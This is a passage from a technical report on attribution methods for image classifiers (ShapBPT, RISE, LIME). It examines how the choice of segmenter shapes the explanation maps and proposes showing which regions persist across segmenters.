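with all three terms calculated for the merged region. The last merge produces the whole picture. The explanation then works down the tree, splitting large regions back into their parts.

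Let v(Q) be the classifier's score when only the region Q is visible. If a region T splits into T₁ and T₂, a pixel *i* in T₁ gets the attribution

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T₁).

In other words, the method averages the pixel's attribution with T₂ visible and with T₂ hidden. If T does not split any further, its pixels share its effect equally:

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = [v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q)] / |T|.

The calculation starts with T as the whole image and Q empty. It approximates the Shapley value by requiring each region outside the current branch of the tree to be either fully visible or fully hidden.

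Further splitting can correct a poor first division. Suppose the classifier is f = 0.1 + 0.6ab + 0.3c and the tree first divides the picture into {a,d} and {b,c}. {a,d} then has an attribution of 0.3, half of which goes to d, the wall. The next split separates a from d, which LIME would have kept together, and gives a, b, c and d their exact Shapley values of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.

The tree can affect the final values even when it divides the picture down to single cells. For the earlier classifier g = 0.1 + 0.9abc, the exact Shapley values of a, b and c are 0.3 each. A tree that first divides the picture into {a,b} and {c,d} gives c 0.45, and a and b 0.225 each. If the first division is {a,c} and {b,d}, b gets 0.45, and a and c get 0.225 each. The values differ because each tree restricts which cells can appear together.

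Splitting every region through *d* levels takes (2/3)(4^d − 1) queries, plus two for the full and empty pictures, or about 10,900 for 128 regions. ShapBPT therefore works within a budget of 100 to 1,000 queries and splits the region with the largest total attribution first. This order, like the second round of DSEG-LIME, can overlook a region whose parts have opposite effects. The pseudocode in *ShapBPT*'s appendix would instead split every region at one level before moving to the next.

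The most useful control is a tree that repeatedly halves the picture along the longer side, ignoring its content. Across seven experiments, the colour-based tree generally scored better than this control with the same formula and budget. With ResNet-50 on 574 photographs, the colour-based tree had a better deletion score and matched the objects' outlines more closely, but had a slightly worse insertion score.

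One experiment replaced the network with an artificial classifier whose score is the visible share of the object's pixels. With this classifier, both trees would give identical values if they split down to single pixels. The colour-based tree's advantage in this experiment was speed, because it got closer to the object's outline with far fewer queries.

The comparison with LIME is less convincing because LIME used one segment for every five queries. With 1,000 queries, it had to estimate 200 coefficients, which leaves a lot of sampling noise.

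ShapBPT also tested its merging rule on 100 photographs with a budget of 100 queries. Dropping the perimeter term lowered the best overlap with the object's outline by 3.8%, while dropping colour lowered it by 24.4%. The choice of tree therefore still matters, at least with a small budget. But the test measured changes in average quality, not how much the explanations from different trees overlapped.

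SAM's masks could provide another kind of tree. ShapBPT's appendix suggests painting them from largest to smallest to remove the overlaps and then merging the resulting regions, but leaves this for future work.

### Masks without fixed boundaries

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses no segmenter. For a 224 × 224 pixel picture, it fills a 7 × 7 grid with random zeros and ones, each with a probability of one half. It enlarges the grid with smooth interpolation and shifts it by a random distance of up to one cell, or 32 pixels, in each direction. The resulting mask darkens the picture by varying amounts instead of cutting pieces out of it.

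RISE repeats this thousands of times and gives each pixel *u* the importance

S(u) = Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(u) / (N × E[M]).

Here f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) is the classifier's score for the picture under mask Mᵢ, Mᵢ(u) is the visibility of pixel u, N is the number of masks, and E[M] is the average visibility. A pixel ranks highly if scores tend to be high when it is visible. The random shifts move the cell boundaries from mask to mask, so no fixed boundary appears in the map.

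The cell size still limits the resolution. Suppose that the score is a weighted sum of pixel values and that only one pixel matters. A perfect map would show a dot, but averaging over the random shifts spreads it into a blob. The map's value is a quarter of its peak 32 pixels to the side of the dot and reaches zero only at 64 pixels. The map would therefore highlight much of the area around a small printed code, however many masks RISE used. Smaller cells would sharpen the map, but each would have less effect on the score, so RISE would need more masks to separate that effect from noise.

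On ImageNet with ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME. However, RISE used 8,000 queries per image and LIME used 1,000. Petsiuk and colleagues kept the 7 × 7 grid throughout, so they did not measure how much the maps depend on cell size. They also report that some maps are noisy, especially when the objects vary in size.

A related remedy for methods that keep their segments is to blend values at the borders. In Pihlgren and Främling's experiments, this roughly halved SLIC's lead in quality over a grid, but the two maps may still have highlighted different regions. Pihlgren and Främling left out RISE's random shifts because some of the attribution formulas they compared couldn't use them, so their segment boundaries stayed in the same places.

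*Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (2024) avoids an outside segmenter by building superpixels from the classifier's own activations. This makes the segments more likely to match what the network distinguishes, but retraining the network may change the segments as well as the values assigned to them.

Changing what replaces the removed parts of an image can also make explanations less sensitive to segmentation settings. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* compared maps made with different settings, including 50 and 150 superpixels for LIME. The maps were more alike when a generative network filled in the removed parts than when they were filled with grey. Unlike the tests of XRAI, EvEx and RISE, this comparison directly measured sensitivity to granularity. But it did not compare segmentation algorithms, and maps can be more alike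 without being more accurate.

### Showing which regions persist

None of these methods removes every choice, so it is useful to show the disagreement between segmenters as well as an average. This report proposes running LIME with ten seeds for each of four segmenters, using the same fill and number of queries, and recording how often each segmenter's runs put each pixel in the top 20% of the picture. A pixel is persistent if it is in the top 20% in at least 80% of the runs with every segmenter. It is specific to one segmenter if it reaches 80% with that one and stays below 20% with each of the others.

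The display should use separate colours for these two groups and a neutral shade for highlighted pixels that meet neither condition. At 1,000 queries per run, the procedure takes 40,000 queries, or 40 seconds at 1,000 queries per second.

The total area of each group should be compared with what unrelated explanations would produce. If four segmenters each highlighted an unrelated 20% of the picture, all four would highlight the same 0.16% of it, and exactly one would highlight 41%. The persistent area can only shrink as more segmenters are added, so the display must list which ones were used. Two versions of SLIC should not count as two independent confirmations.

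Chowdhury and Dubey already use a similar display within a single MOXIE front. It colours the regions that each larger explanation adds or drops, and a composite picture marks where each region first appears. They don't combine results from different segmenters, so the display can't show which regions persist across segmenters.

Keeping only the regions that persist across segmenters would be a mistake. On most of the scanned pages where the printed code ranked first with text boxes, an explanation limited to the top-five regions shared by text boxes and SLIC would have left the code out. A region specific to one segmenter is worth testing directly, which takes one more query for each fill. Persistent regions need the same test, since all the segmenters may share the same error.

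The results should list each removal counterfactual, along with its shrunken versions, instead of averaging the counterfactuals. In the four-cell picture, {a,d} and {b,c} share no cell, so averaging them would highlight the whole picture evenly and hide the two separate ways to change the prediction.

### When one segmenter is the right choice

Telnoff and colleagues take the opposing view that segmentation is part of the explanation method and should suit the kind of picture. Their text boxes gave much better rankings than SLIC or Quickshift, so averaging all three would probably have made the explanation worse. Averaging would also have lowered the code's rank on the pages where SLIC ranked it low.

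In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set a network's weights by hand to count the pixels of certain colours in pictures made of plain patches, so they knew which pixels it used. LIME passed their test with SAM's segments but failed it with Felzenszwalb's algorithm and Quickshift. This adds good evidence that one suitable segmenter can beat several unsuitable ones, but it doesn't show that SAM is generally the right choice. Every pixel in a patch counts equally in this network, so segments that follow the patches are ideal by design.

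A user can also choose a partition deliberately because its segments are the units they want the explanation to use. A radiologist may want to know which lobe of the lung affected a prediction, and an auditor may want to know which field on a form did. Disagreement with explanations from a different partition would then not be an error. The user should choose the units before seeing the explanations, since it is easy to prefer whichever segmenter highlights the expected object.

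Anyone reporting the explanation should state the segmenter and its settings, the rules used to turn its masks into a partition, the fill, and the number and sizes of the segments. They should also state what the segments can't isolate, such as a mark smaller than the minimum mask size.

A vocabulary of segments can be inadequate even when it is declared. If the segments don't cover the whole picture, as with text boxes, it is useful to check the classifier's score with all of them covered at once. If the score stays high, something outside the boxes, such as a logo or the page layout, may be enough for the prediction. The fill used to cover the boxes could also keep the score high, so the check is worth repeating with a different fill.

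Limiting the conclusion to the segments tested also helps. "Among the text boxes on this page, the code had the largest effect" can be true whatever SLIC highlights. The broader claim that the classifier relied mainly on the code needs evidence that doesn't depend on the text boxes.
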